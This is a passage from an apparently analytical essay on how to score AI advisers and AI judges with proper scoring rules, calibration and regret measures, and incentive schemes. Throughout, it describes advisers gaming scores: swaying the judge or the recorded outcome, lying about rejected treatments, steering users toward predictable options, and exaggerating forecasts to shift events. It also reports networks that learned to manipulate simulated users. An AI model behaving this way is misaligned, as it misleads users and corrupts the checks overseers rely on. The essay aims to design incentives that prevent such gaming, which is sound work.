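The formula implies an action threshold. A customer who isn't sure whether the cheapest television has 8K resolution should buy it if the probability that it does is above 0.5, because a gain of 1 and a loss of 1 balance at even odds. For a customer who can return it easily, a mistake might score −0.25, and the threshold would be 0.2. For a customer who can't return it and would struggle to replace the money, a mistake might score −4, and the threshold would be 0.8. A chatbot could give the right advice to one of these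 customers and the wrong advice to another and get the same score from the formula.

The participants weren't using their own preferences either, because the experimenters told them which feature to look for. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that real users differ in their preferences and risk tolerance, so the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different users. They suggest modeling users individually.

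The experiment also had no equivalent of option X. Its results scored between −1 and 1, so a five-point scale did not have to compress them much. The experiment therefore could not show whether hindsight ratings would steer a chatbot away from advice that usually pleases people but occasionally ruins them.

Such harms may also come too late for the rating. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far feedback can go wrong if it ignores everything after N periods. If each period counts for a fraction γ as much as the one before, and the value of a period can vary by at most R, the difference in utility between two pieces of advice can be wrong by up to

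γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the possible error is 3.1 after ten periods and 0.05 after fifty. A customer can check a television's resolution within a day, but a student may need years to find out whether a course was worth taking.

Other researchers get hindsight from the conversation itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which a model reads the user's next message and reassesses its previous answer. If the user complains that they asked for only a yes or a no, training makes the model less likely to use the words it would avoid after reading the complaint. This can correct an ignored instruction with almost no extra effort, but the method gets no feedback after the conversation ends, and a buyer who discovers a problem at home may never come back to complain.

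### Outcome bias in AI judges

AI models increasingly do the rating, and they have biases too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests AI judges for known biases, including favouring longer answers and "fallacy oversight", which means ignoring errors of reasoning and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Fallacy oversight resembles outcome bias, although a correct answer to a logic problem doesn't depend on luck the way a patient's recovery does. In Atkinson's study, a standard AI judge gave higher marks to fluent arguments for stepping in than to a correct recommendation to do nothing.

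Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested 11 recent models for something closer to outcome bias. Some AI agents write notes about what worked and read them before the next task. Nakayashiki made up 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools. In a log of at least 180 past uses of each tool, one had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. A model read about a run in which an agent used one of the tools and succeeded or failed by chance, and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh copy of the same model then read the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

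After the better tool failed by chance, the model chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time when it read the lesson from that failure, and 0.4 per cent of the time when it read an irrelevant note instead. The model had the log in both cases, and the better tool's record there was still well ahead after the extra failure. Lessons from lucky successes with the worse tool had no comparable effect.

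Some of these switches may have been reasonable, since a tool that has just failed might be broken. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, which rules out this reason for switching. The effect was 4 percentage points in those tasks and 18 points in the others. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed a clear effect. For five others, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Nakayashiki could rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

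Nakayashiki also told the models to consider whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew at the time. This lowered the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and allowing them to say that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1 per cent.

Such instructions make sense when the model can see the probabilities and the only goal is to succeed. They are riskier for an AI judge that grades advice to people, because a user's reaction to an outcome may be the judge's only evidence of what the user values. A judge that disregards that reaction has to assume the user's utilities, as the scorer did in assuming that protection cost both growers 35.

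## Does having an AI adviser state probabilities restore the guarantee?

The scorer had to guess what protection cost the two growers because it was grading recommendations. If the adviser states the probability of frost instead, the scorer can check it against the weather without knowing anyone's costs. This suggests that the adviser, which may be an AI system, should state probabilities, and the scorer should grade them with a proper rule. The user would say how much each result matters to them, and a calculation would combine those values with the probabilities to find the best action.

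When the adviser states a probability of 0.3, the sprinkler grower rightly protects the crop and the heater grower rightly leaves it unprotected. The adviser's Brier score is the same whichever grower gets the forecast. A patient who dreads surgery can likewise weigh that dread against a stated probability without the adviser needing to know about it.

Weather forecasts show how much users can lose when they get only a yes or no. Palmer and Richardson compared how well two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted days with more than 5 mm of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. One was a single detailed forecast, which either predicts that much rain or doesn't. The other was an ensemble of many model runs, in which the share of runs with that much rain gives its probability. The ensemble was worth more to users at every ratio of cost to loss. The single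 forecast was worth nothing to users with very low or very high ratios, who would have done at least as well by relying on the historical frequency of rain. These values assume that users act exactly when the probability passes their threshold.

### One score for many users

As the earlier example of many growers showed, if users each have 1 to lose and their costs of protection are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average cost is half the Brier score plus an amount that doesn't depend on the reported probability. Ranking advisers by their Brier scores on the same nights therefore also ranks them by their average cost to these users. Palmer and Richardson credit Allan Murphy with an equivalent result in 1966.

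This gives the Brier score a practical meaning. The adviser who said 0.1 on half the nights and 0.5 on the rest had an average Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the one who always said 0.3. Half of that difference is 0.02, so users save an average of 2 per night for every 100 at stake with the sharper forecasts. The grower with a threshold of 0.2 saves 5 per night, while users with thresholds above 0.5 save nothing because they never protect with either adviser.

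The average can also hide harm concentrated on a few users. When the seller of frost protection believed the probability of frost was 0.15 but said 0.21, this misled only the users with thresholds between those two numbers. For every 100 at stake, users lose an average of 0.18 from the lie (0.06²/2 of the stake), but a grower with a threshold of 0.2 loses 5.

### Schervish's theorem

Few real populations have evenly spread thresholds. *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (Schervish, 1989) shows that other proper scores correspond to populations with other spreads of thresholds. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains this result by giving each threshold t a weight m(t), which combines how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much is at stake in it.

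Compared with a user who knew the weather in advance, a user who protects on a mild night wastes t, and a user who leaves the crop exposed to frost loses an extra 1 − t. Adding up these losses for everyone whom a report of q leads to the wrong action gives the adviser's penalty:

- if the event happens, the integral of (1 − t)m(t) from q to 1
- if it does not, the integral of t m(t) from 0 to q

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the logarithmic score.

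*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) includes a short proof that every smooth, strictly proper score has this form. Let s₁(t) and s₀(t) be the penalties for reporting t when the event does and doesn't happen. An adviser who believes t can't gain by changing the report slightly, so

t s₁′(t) + (1 − t)s₀′(t) = 0

It follows that s₀′(t)/t equals −s₁′(t)/(1 − t), and this shared value is the weight m(t). A scorer who picks a proper score therefore also decides how much each kind of user counts, even if unintentionally.

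The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 0.5 a weight of 4 and a threshold of 0.01 a weight of 101. Levinstein thinks this roughly suits someone deciding whether to insure a house against fire, because a 1 per cent risk and a 0.01 per cent risk call for very different policies. It suits extremely small risks less well, since nobody would act differently if a risk were one in ten million rather than one in a million. For everyday decisions about rain, Levinstein prefers the spherical score, another proper rule, which gives thresholds near 0.5 almost three times the weight of those near 0 or 1.

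The two forecasts compared earlier, 0.01 and 0.20 for an event with a probability of 0.10, mislead different people, and these weights explain why the Brier and logarithmic scores ranked them differently.

| True probability 0.10 | Adviser says 0.01 | Adviser says 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of the users misled | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Their mistake | Failing to protect | Protecting needlessly |
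| Extra expected Brier penalty | 0.0081 | 0.0100 |
| Extra expected logarithmic penalty | 0.144 | 0.037 |

Under the logarithmic score, a user with a threshold of 0.02 counts more than six times as much as one with a threshold of 0.15, so misleading users with low thresholds worsens an adviser's score more. If one adviser served users at least as well as another at every threshold, no proper score would rank it lower.

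### Users with unknown utilities

A scorer who knew the users' utilities could choose the weights to match them. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask what a forecaster can guarantee when those utilities are unknown. They measure a user's regret relative to acting every time on the event's overall frequency.

An example from Kleinberg and colleagues, adapted here to frost, shows that a good Brier score doesn't protect every user. Suppose frost comes on half of the nights, and a forecaster says 0 or 1 each night and is right 80 per cent of the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from saying 0.5 every night. A grower can prevent a loss of 100 for a cost of 10. If the forecast is always 0.5, the grower protects every night and pays 10. With the better-scoring forecaster, the grower protects on only half of the nights, at an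 average cost of 5, but loses 100 on the one night in ten when frost follows a forecast of 0, so the average total is 15 per night. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, under any bounded proper score, a forecaster can do as well as one who always states the overall frequency and still leave some user with substantial regret.

The forecaster in the example was overconfident. Saying 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1 would have led this grower to protect every night. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if a user's utilities lie between −1 and 1, the user's total regret is at most four times the forecaster's calibration error. But perfect calibration isn't necessary. They define the U-calibration error as the largest regret that any user with bounded utilities could have, and give an algorithm that keeps its expected value within a constant multiple of √T over T forecasts. Even an algorithm that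 knew the user's utilities could not achieve a better rate, and the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the weather in advance. No algorithm can guarantee that calibration error grows this slowly in the worst case.

This guarantee is modest, because the forecasts only have to serve each user as well as a constant forecast of the overall frequency would. Suppose frost comes every other night, and an adviser says 0.75 before each frosty night and 0.25 before each mild one, a pattern adapted from *Calibeating*. Every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a forecast of 0.5 every night, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a grower with a threshold of 0.2 protects every night at a cost of 20, and could have halved the total cost by learning that this adviser's 0.25 means no frost.

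A user has swap regret if they could have done better by consistently responding differently to some of the forecasts. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) contrasts this stricter measure with the regret behind U-calibration. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user has swap regret, whatever their decision. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, the largest swap regret that any user with bounded utilities could have. For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu found a method that keeps swap regret to roughly √T for all users at once.

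The problem is harder when there are several possible outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still leave some users with high regret. *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) gives a single forecasting method whose expected regret, over T forecasts with K outcomes, is at most 4√(KT) under every bounded proper score and grows only logarithmically under smooth ones. This bounds the expected regret of any user chosen in advance, but not of whichever user turns out to be worst off. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) shows that a strong enough swap-regret guarantee that holds regardless of how many actions users have would require a breakthrough in calibrated forecasting.

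### Honest forecasts that hold something back

A calibrated adviser can still steer users by giving less detail. Suppose the seller could forecast 0.1 on some nights and 0.5 on others, but says 0.3 every night to sell more protection. The grower with a threshold of 0.2 then buys it every night instead of every other night, yet has no swap regret, because buying is the best response to a constant 0.3.

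*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies predictions that a sender designs to influence the people who receive them. If the predictions are calibrated for the decisions at hand, the receivers can't gain by changing how they respond to them. But the receivers may still be worse off than if the sender had told them everything it knew.

The Brier score discourages this tactic. Saying 0.3 every night raises the seller's average Brier score by 0.04. If each point costs the seller 100, the seller loses 4 a night and gains an average of 0.5 in commissions. *Calibeating* concludes that a scorer should test experts with the Brier score, not calibration alone.

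### Asking about what matters

The division of labour works only if the forecasts cover what the user cares about. Suppose the chance of recovery is 0.50 with surgery and 0.25 with physiotherapy, but surgery leaves one patient in ten with lasting nerve damage and physiotherapy never does. For a patient who considers this damage three times as bad as recovery is good, surgery is worth 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and physiotherapy is worth 0.25. If the clinic asks only about recovery, the adviser can report both probabilities honestly, get the best expected score, and still lead this patient to choose surgery.

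Adding a question about nerve damage solves the problem when the patient's utilities are additive, meaning the harm of the damage doesn't depend on whether the injury heals. If the utilities interact, the calculation requires the probability of each combination of results. For ten yes-or-no results, that could mean 1,023 probabilities for each treatment.

The scorer must also be able to determine the answer to every question. "Will the operation go well?" is too vague to score. "Will the patient climb a flight of stairs without stopping at the six-month check-up?" can be scored, but the patient may care more about sleeping through the night. Making a question more precise makes it easier to score but may move it further from what the user wanted to know.

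### Who chooses the questions

Whoever chooses the questions can influence the decision even if every answer is honest. A surgeon might ask only about recovery, and a physiotherapist only about nerve damage. The choice of time period can also mislead. If the chance of frost is 0.05 on each of the next seven nights, independently, the chance of at least one frost that week is about 0.30. A seller who quotes the weekly figure to a grower with a nightly threshold of 0.2 may sell seven nights of protection at 20 a night, when the expected loss is 5 a night. The adviser who supplied the weekly figure would still deserve a good score, because the figure is correct.

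Which options an adviser lists also matters. The chatbot that showed a customer only the $950 dishwasher could have given an accurate probability that the racks would adjust. A score for forecasts doesn't penalise an adviser for leaving out the $770 model or reward one for suggesting it.

An adviser who picks the questions may also prefer easy ones. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is 0.21 when the probability is 0.3, but about 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The adviser can therefore lower its average score by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain, even if those questions do little to help the user.

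Users can choose the questions themselves, but they often consult an adviser because they don't know what to ask. They could ask the adviser what else to consider, or ask a second adviser with different interests. Either may help a great deal, but proper scoring rules apply to probabilities, so they provide no guarantee about a list of things to consider.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

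*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low enough and will otherwise rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Boutilier's compensation rule pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels that gain, leaving only the proper score. Boutilier proves that a payment keeps a forecaster with a stake in the decision honest only if it has this form. The forecaster doesn't have to know the mayor's threshold, because the mayor can promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the eventual decision.

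The seller who believes the probability is 0.15 but states 0.21 earns a commission of 1 and loses 0.36 in score, a net gain of 0.64. If the scorer deducts 1 whenever the grower buys protection, the deduction cancels the commission and the lie leaves the seller 0.36 worse off. The deduction also removes the seller's reason to steer the grower by choosing misleading questions, since the seller no longer gains from a sale, however it comes about.

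The seller might refuse to give a forecast. If the grower would buy protection without one, the seller can say nothing and keep the commission. To be sure of a forecast, the scorer has to offer at least as much as the seller would expect to earn from the decision the seller likes best. This makes it expensive to consult an adviser with a large stake, unless the adviser and the decision maker want the same thing.

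The scorer must also know how large the stake is. If the commission could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and the scorer deducts 1, the seller may still have a stake of up to 0.5 in the decision. A lie of size d costs the seller 100d², so the seller won't move a report by more than about 0.07. Such a lie changes the grower's decision only if the seller's belief is within 0.07 of the grower's threshold, so the grower loses at most about 7. Paying 1,000 per point of score would reduce these limits to about 0.02 and 2. Boutilier proves more general limits of this kind.

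The developer of an AI adviser could apply the same deduction to the training reward. The developer could look up the commission on a purchase, but measuring a preference the system had learned in training for certain decisions would be much harder.

### Influence over the recorded outcome

A proper score assumes that the adviser can't affect what the scorer records. Della Penna shows what happens otherwise with an event whose probability is 0.5. An honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Suppose the adviser can raise the chance that the scorer records a "yes" to 0.5 + e, and reports 0.5 + e. The expected score becomes

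(0.5 + e)(0.5 − e) = 0.25 − e²

Lower scores are better, so a shift of e improves the adviser's score by e². A shift of 0.1 improves it by 0.01, and an adviser with complete control over the record can get a perfect score.

This could happen without any tampering. A patient who has heard that recovery is 90 per cent likely may be more willing to tell the clinic that they have recovered. The adviser's report may also sway an AI judge that reads it before deciding whether the forecast came true. Della Penna cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour text they recognise as their own. Using a separate model, or a separate call to the same one, doesn't solve the problem if the judge still sees the report.

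Under the Brier score, an adviser gains very little from a slight influence on the record, but other ways of scoring can be more vulnerable. If an adviser scores 1 for calling the outcome correctly, being able to shift the record by e is worth e. If the judge already leans towards "yes" by e, an adviser who panders to the judge scores 2e more by saying "yes" than by saying "no". When e is 0.1, these gains are 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.01 under the Brier score.

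The most direct remedy is to keep the report away from whoever records the outcome. The scorer can also send a random share of cases to an independent judge whom the adviser can't reach, which reduces the adviser's influence in proportion. If half of the cases go to that judge, the effective shift falls by half.

All of this concerns the record, but a forecast can also change what actually happens or determine which treatment's result the scorer sees. Levinstein excludes these cases by assuming that neither the user's action nor the stated probability affects the event. That assumption holds for frost but not when the user is choosing between surgery and physiotherapy.

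### Results that are vague, distant or never checked

Many people want advice on questions that no simple measurement can settle, such as whether a degree will be worth the money. An adviser can forecast something more definite, like the chance that the student will pass the first year. The scorer can check the result within a year, but someone still has to judge how strongly passing indicates that the degree was worthwhile, and the score doesn't cover that judgment.

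If checking is possible but expensive, the scorer can check a random sample and weight those scores to account for the unchecked cases, as the clinic did when it chose treatments at random.

When a result is a matter of judgment, an expert panel can decide it. The adviser's best report is then the probability that the panel will say yes. If the panel is right nine times out of ten, whether the true answer is yes or no, an adviser who believes the probability of yes is 0.95 should report 0.86. A scorer who knows the panel's error rate can calculate the original 0.95 from that report. But if the panel shares the adviser's mistakes, the adviser will get good scores for repeating them.

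Della Penna also considers using other advisers' reports to settle a question. Paying all the advisers according to one shared verdict works badly when they have much the same information, because each adviser's reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. Scoring each adviser against a verdict that leaves out their own report avoids this problem, but it rewards advisers for predicting what others will say, which is useful only if the others know something about the truth.

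For forecasts that nobody will check, users can look at the adviser's record on similar questions that scorers did check. This is reasonable if the adviser answers both kinds in the same way. But if the adviser can tell which questions the scorer will check, the score gives it no incentive to be careful with the others. The scorer can help by keeping secret which questions it will check until the adviser has answered, although this won't work for questions that everybody knows can't be checked.

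## What if the stated probabilities decide which action is taken?

If a clinic uses an adviser's probabilities to choose between two treatments, those probabilities also determine which forecast the clinic can check. This can let the adviser raise their expected score by lying.

Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that fits surgery and physiotherapy. The clinic asks for the chance of recovery under each treatment, gives the patient the treatment with the higher number, and scores only the forecast for that treatment. The score is 1 + log₁₀ of the probability that the adviser gave to the actual result, a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better. The true chances are 0.50 for surgery and 0.25 for physiotherapy. An honest report leads to surgery, and the adviser expects

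1 + 0.5 log₁₀ 0.5 + 0.5 log₁₀ 0.5 ≈ 0.70

If the adviser instead says that surgery has a 0.20 chance, the clinic chooses physiotherapy. The adviser's honest forecast for physiotherapy then has an expected score of

1 + 0.25 log₁₀ 0.25 + 0.75 log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ 0.76

| | Honest report | Understating surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance with surgery | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Stated chance with physiotherapy | 0.25 | 0.25 |
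| Treatment chosen | Surgery | Physiotherapy |
| Expected score, 1 + log₁₀ (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Patient's chance of recovery | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The lie halves the patient's chance of recovery and can't be detected from the records. A quarter of the patients recover with physiotherapy, as the adviser predicted, so the adviser looks perfectly calibrated. Because no patient has surgery, there are no surgical outcomes to check the false 0.20 against.

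The adviser gains because the result of physiotherapy is more predictable. If surgery worked 90 per cent of the time and physiotherapy 60 per cent, the better treatment would also be the more predictable one, and the adviser would have no reason to lie. With two treatments and a score that treats recovery and non-recovery alike, the adviser has a reason to lie when the chances of recovery add up to less than 100 per cent.

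To improve the expected score in this example, the adviser has to lie about the treatment that the clinic will reject. Exaggerating physiotherapy's chance to 0.51 would also change the decision, but the clinic would then score that number, and the expected Brier score would be 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 for honesty.

Other ways of choosing can reward a forecaster for lying about the treatment that patients actually get. Suppose a clinic prefers physiotherapy, because it is cheaper, as long as its chance of success is at least 0.3. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.25, the clinic chooses surgery and the expected Brier score is 0.25. Falsely reporting 0.30 leads the clinic to choose physiotherapy and gives the forecaster a better expected score of 0.19. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if decision makers may respond to forecasts in any way they like, the only ordinary scoring rules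 that never reward lying about the chosen action are those that give the same score whatever happens.

Markets have a related problem. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed running a separate prediction market for each option and cancelling the markets for the options not chosen. Such a market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues imagine a company whose markets give solar energy a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind energy 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, the solar market is cancelled, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an average of 2/9 for the correction. The trader lies about wind to get paid for knowing more about solar, not because solar's outcome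 is easier to predict.

### Why no payment rewards honesty about every option

Suppose that some payment made reporting all their beliefs honestly an adviser's only best choice. One adviser believes that the chances are 0.50 for surgery and 0.25 for physiotherapy, and another believes that they are 0.50 and 0.10. If both report honestly, the clinic is certain to choose surgery in either case.

Both advisers expect half of surgery patients to recover, so they agree on the expected payment for each of the reports "0.50 and 0.25" and "0.50 and 0.10". Strictly rewarding both advisers for honesty would require the first adviser to expect more from the first report and the second adviser to expect more from the second. No payment rule can do this, because the advisers agree on both expected payments. The proof allows the payment to depend on the entire report in any way, and needs only that the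 clinic rejects one treatment for certain.

The scorer could require only that the adviser lead the clinic to the best treatment and be honest about that one. Othman and Sandholm proved that even this is impossible if the score treats all outcomes alike. An honest adviser's expected payment is a convex function of the chance of recovery. If recovery and non-recovery are interchangeable, this function has the same value at 0.25 and 0.75. Its value at 0.50, halfway between them, can't be higher, so an honest adviser never expects a higher payment for recommending surgery than for recommending physiotherapy. The result doesn't apply to the payment 2qy − q², which is higher when the patient recovers.

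### Giving every option some chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision maker can restore a strict incentive for honesty about every option by giving each one some chance of selection, whatever the forecasts, and dividing the score by the chosen option's probability of selection. For markets, they prove that every option must have some chance of selection. With a single adviser, the decision maker can sometimes choose an option with certainty, but only after forecasts so exceptional that Chen and colleagues doubt this would help in practice.

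Suppose the clinic gives patients the treatment with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other treatment 10 per cent of the time. If it divides each score by the probability of giving the treatment the patient received, an adviser's expected score is the sum of the ordinary expected scores for both treatments, whichever one the clinic favours. With the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest report gives 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, while saying 0.20 for surgery raises the total to 0.53. If the clinic chose randomly but didn't divide the scores, the adviser would still do better by lying, with an expected score of 0.20 against 0.24 for honesty.

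The decision maker can make the chance of taking an unpromising option as small as they like, but a smaller chance makes the score more volatile. If the clinic chooses a treatment 1 per cent of the time, it has to multiply the score for that treatment by 100. The adviser could then lose up to 100 points, rather than 1 point, on a single patient, which would worry a risk-averse adviser.

The decision maker must also be willing to take an option that is bad according to the forecasts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that advisers may not believe the decision maker would do so. The decision maker doesn't have to set the options' probabilities in advance, but the advisers must expect every option to have some chance of being chosen. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they make their choices, and that training an AI system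 on very rare choices takes a lot of data.

### Making advisers compete

Hudson proposes using at least two advisers, so that the decision maker can always take the best option. Each adviser forecasts the result of every option. Once the result of the chosen option is known, each adviser receives an ordinary proper score minus the average score of the others, so these differences add up to zero. Steering a patient towards a more predictable treatment would improve all the advisers' ordinary scores equally, so no adviser gains from it.

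In one version, the decision maker is optimistic and uses the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one adviser honestly forecasts 0.50 for surgery and the other lies and says 0.20. The clinic uses the 0.50 and still chooses surgery. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and the honest adviser's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both advisers say 0.20, the clinic chooses physiotherapy and they tie. But either adviser could switch to an honest 0.50, which would bring the clinic back to surgery, and win by 0.09.

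Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best option in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no adviser can gain by changing only their own report. All the advisers are honest about that option, but they gain nothing from either honesty or lying about the others. A decision maker willing to choose at random among several acceptable options can strictly reward honesty about each of those, without ever risking an option that looks disastrous. Hudson also proves that any rule achieving the basic result while treating outcomes alike must be zero-sum.

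If there are only two advisers, a decision maker who maximises expected utility can average their forecasts instead of using the most favourable ones. With more advisers, averaging can fail. Suppose six advisers all say that surgery has no chance of success and physiotherapy has a 0.25 chance. If one of them dissented, the decision wouldn't change, because even a forecast of 1 for surgery and 0 for physiotherapy would bring the averages only to 0.17 and 0.21.

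These proofs assume that all the advisers know the same true probabilities, but people often consult several advisers because they know different things. Suppose both advisers know that surgery's chance is 0.50, but only the first knows that physiotherapy's is 0.25, while the second believes it is 0.45. The clinic averages their forecasts. If both are honest, it chooses surgery and the advisers tie. If the first adviser instead says 0.10 for surgery, the averages become 0.30 for surgery and 0.35 for physiotherapy, so the clinic chooses physiotherapy and the first adviser expects to win by 0.04.

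This lie would not mislead an optimistic clinic, but honest overconfidence could. If the second adviser believed that physiotherapy had a 0.55 chance, the clinic would choose it. The first adviser would expect to win by 0.09, and so would have no reason to prevent the mistake.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The networks forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated user was more likely to take the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how each forecast would affect the user's choice.

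Under ordinary training, the networks became very accurate about the actions the user took because they learned to steer the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

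In one version of the experiment, each network competed against an identical copy of itself. Hudson notes that this has almost the same effect on training as ignoring the forecast's influence on the user. In the second experiment, Hudson got better results by randomly switching off parts of the network so that the two competitors differed slightly. Both competitors still came from the same model, so the experiments are only a mild test of what happens when advisers know different things.

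### Settling for honesty about the chosen option

A scorer can also accept that forecasts for rejected options will be unreliable. If the clinic pays 2qy − q² for the treatment it chooses, the adviser does best by getting the clinic to choose surgery and stating surgery's true chance. Any forecast below 0.5 for physiotherapy gives the adviser the same payment.

This is enough for a patient who cares only about recovering. A patient who dreads surgery needs to know both chances, and the adviser's payment is also based on the wrong goal for this patient. Basing the payment on the patient's utility would correct the goal, but Hudson objects that utility is often hard to specify.

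Boeken and colleagues suggest a way to avoid specifying it when several similar patients have the same treatment on the strength of the same forecast. If n patients have a treatment, a fraction r of them recover, and the adviser's forecast was q, the scorer charges

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

If the true chance is p, the expected charge is (q − p)². The formula removes the part of the Brier score that depends on how predictable the result is. Suppose two patients have surgery after a forecast that each has a 0.5 chance of recovery. The charge is 0.25 if both recover or neither does, and −0.25 if exactly one does. These two charges are equally likely, so an honest adviser expects a charge of zero.

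An honest forecast for physiotherapy also has an expected charge of zero, so the adviser no longer gains by steering patients towards it, but doesn't lose by doing so either. The method needs at least two patients for every treatment the clinic uses, so it can't help a company with a one-off decision.

### When a forecast changes the event itself

In the clinic, the forecast affects recovery only through the choice of treatment. A published forecast can also change an event directly, for example by setting off a bank run. An honest forecast is then one that is still correct after it is published.

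Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what proper scores reward when forecasts have such effects. In one of their models, the true probability changes in proportion to the forecast. Suppose that a newspaper publishes a probability q that a bank will suffer a run, and that the true probability is then

0.7 + 0.25(q − 0.7)

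The only honest forecast is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the adviser says 0.8 instead, the true probability rises to 0.725 and the expected score improves to 0.205, the best any forecast can achieve. The adviser then overstates the risk of a run and also slightly increases it. If the forecast had twice as much influence, the adviser would score best by saying a run was certain, which would raise the true probability to 0.85 and give an expected score of 0.15.

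The size of the error depends on the scoring rule and on the influence of the forecast. Let a be the change in the true probability for each unit of change in the forecast, and let G be the convex curve that defines the scoring rule. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, it exceeds the true probability by

aG′(q)/G″(q)

For the Brier score, this equals a(q − ½). In the bank example it is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. It is zero when q is one half. Otherwise the adviser exaggerates, stating a probability further from one half than q.

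Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this problem in some cases. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and best-scoring. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. The simulations show that large errors are possible, but they don't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events.

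For yes-or-no events, a scorer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve whose slope grows exponentially. But the stakes then become very uneven. To keep the error to 0.01 in the bank example, the scorer would have to penalise a small misreport about 65 times as heavily when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees such a small error has stakes that vary enormously, and that for three or more outcomes no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper rules can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and had constructed a simple class of rules that removes this incentive in a model that includes audits.

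Sometimes an adviser could honestly give any of several forecasts, because each would prove correct if announced. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which this is true of three forecasts of the probability of a run: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The public would presumably prefer 0.1, but 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score. The adviser gets a better expected score, 0.05, by saying that a run is certain, which raises its true probability to about 0.95.

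There may also be no honest forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a Covid-19 outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any forecast above one half then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast allows it. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving one forecast with distancing and another without it. Boeken and colleagues show that this works whenever the forecast affects the event only through the action it is conditional on. But the officials then use the two forecasts to choose an action, so the forecaster may have a reason to lie about the action they will reject, as with surgery.

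### A predictor with no stake in its answers

A developer can train an AI system without rewarding it for its influence. In the first bank example, if the system starts by forecasting 0.5, the true probability becomes 0.65. The developer then trains it towards 0.65, treating that number as fixed. The new forecast makes the true probability 0.69, and further rounds bring the forecast to the honest 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. If there are several honest forecasts, the result depends on where training starts. For the second bank, starting at 0.5 leads to 0.1, and starting at 0.7 leads to 0.9.

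*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation for a general-purpose system called Scientist AI. Its developers would train a predictor on a fixed set of records. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after updating a given set of prior beliefs on all the records. The records would distinguish direct observations and proofs from people's claims, so that the predictor learned to estimate what is true instead of imitating what people say.

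Developers could not use the effects of the predictor's released answers to train it, reward it or choose between versions of it. They could add later events to a new predictor's training records, but only as ordinary observations.

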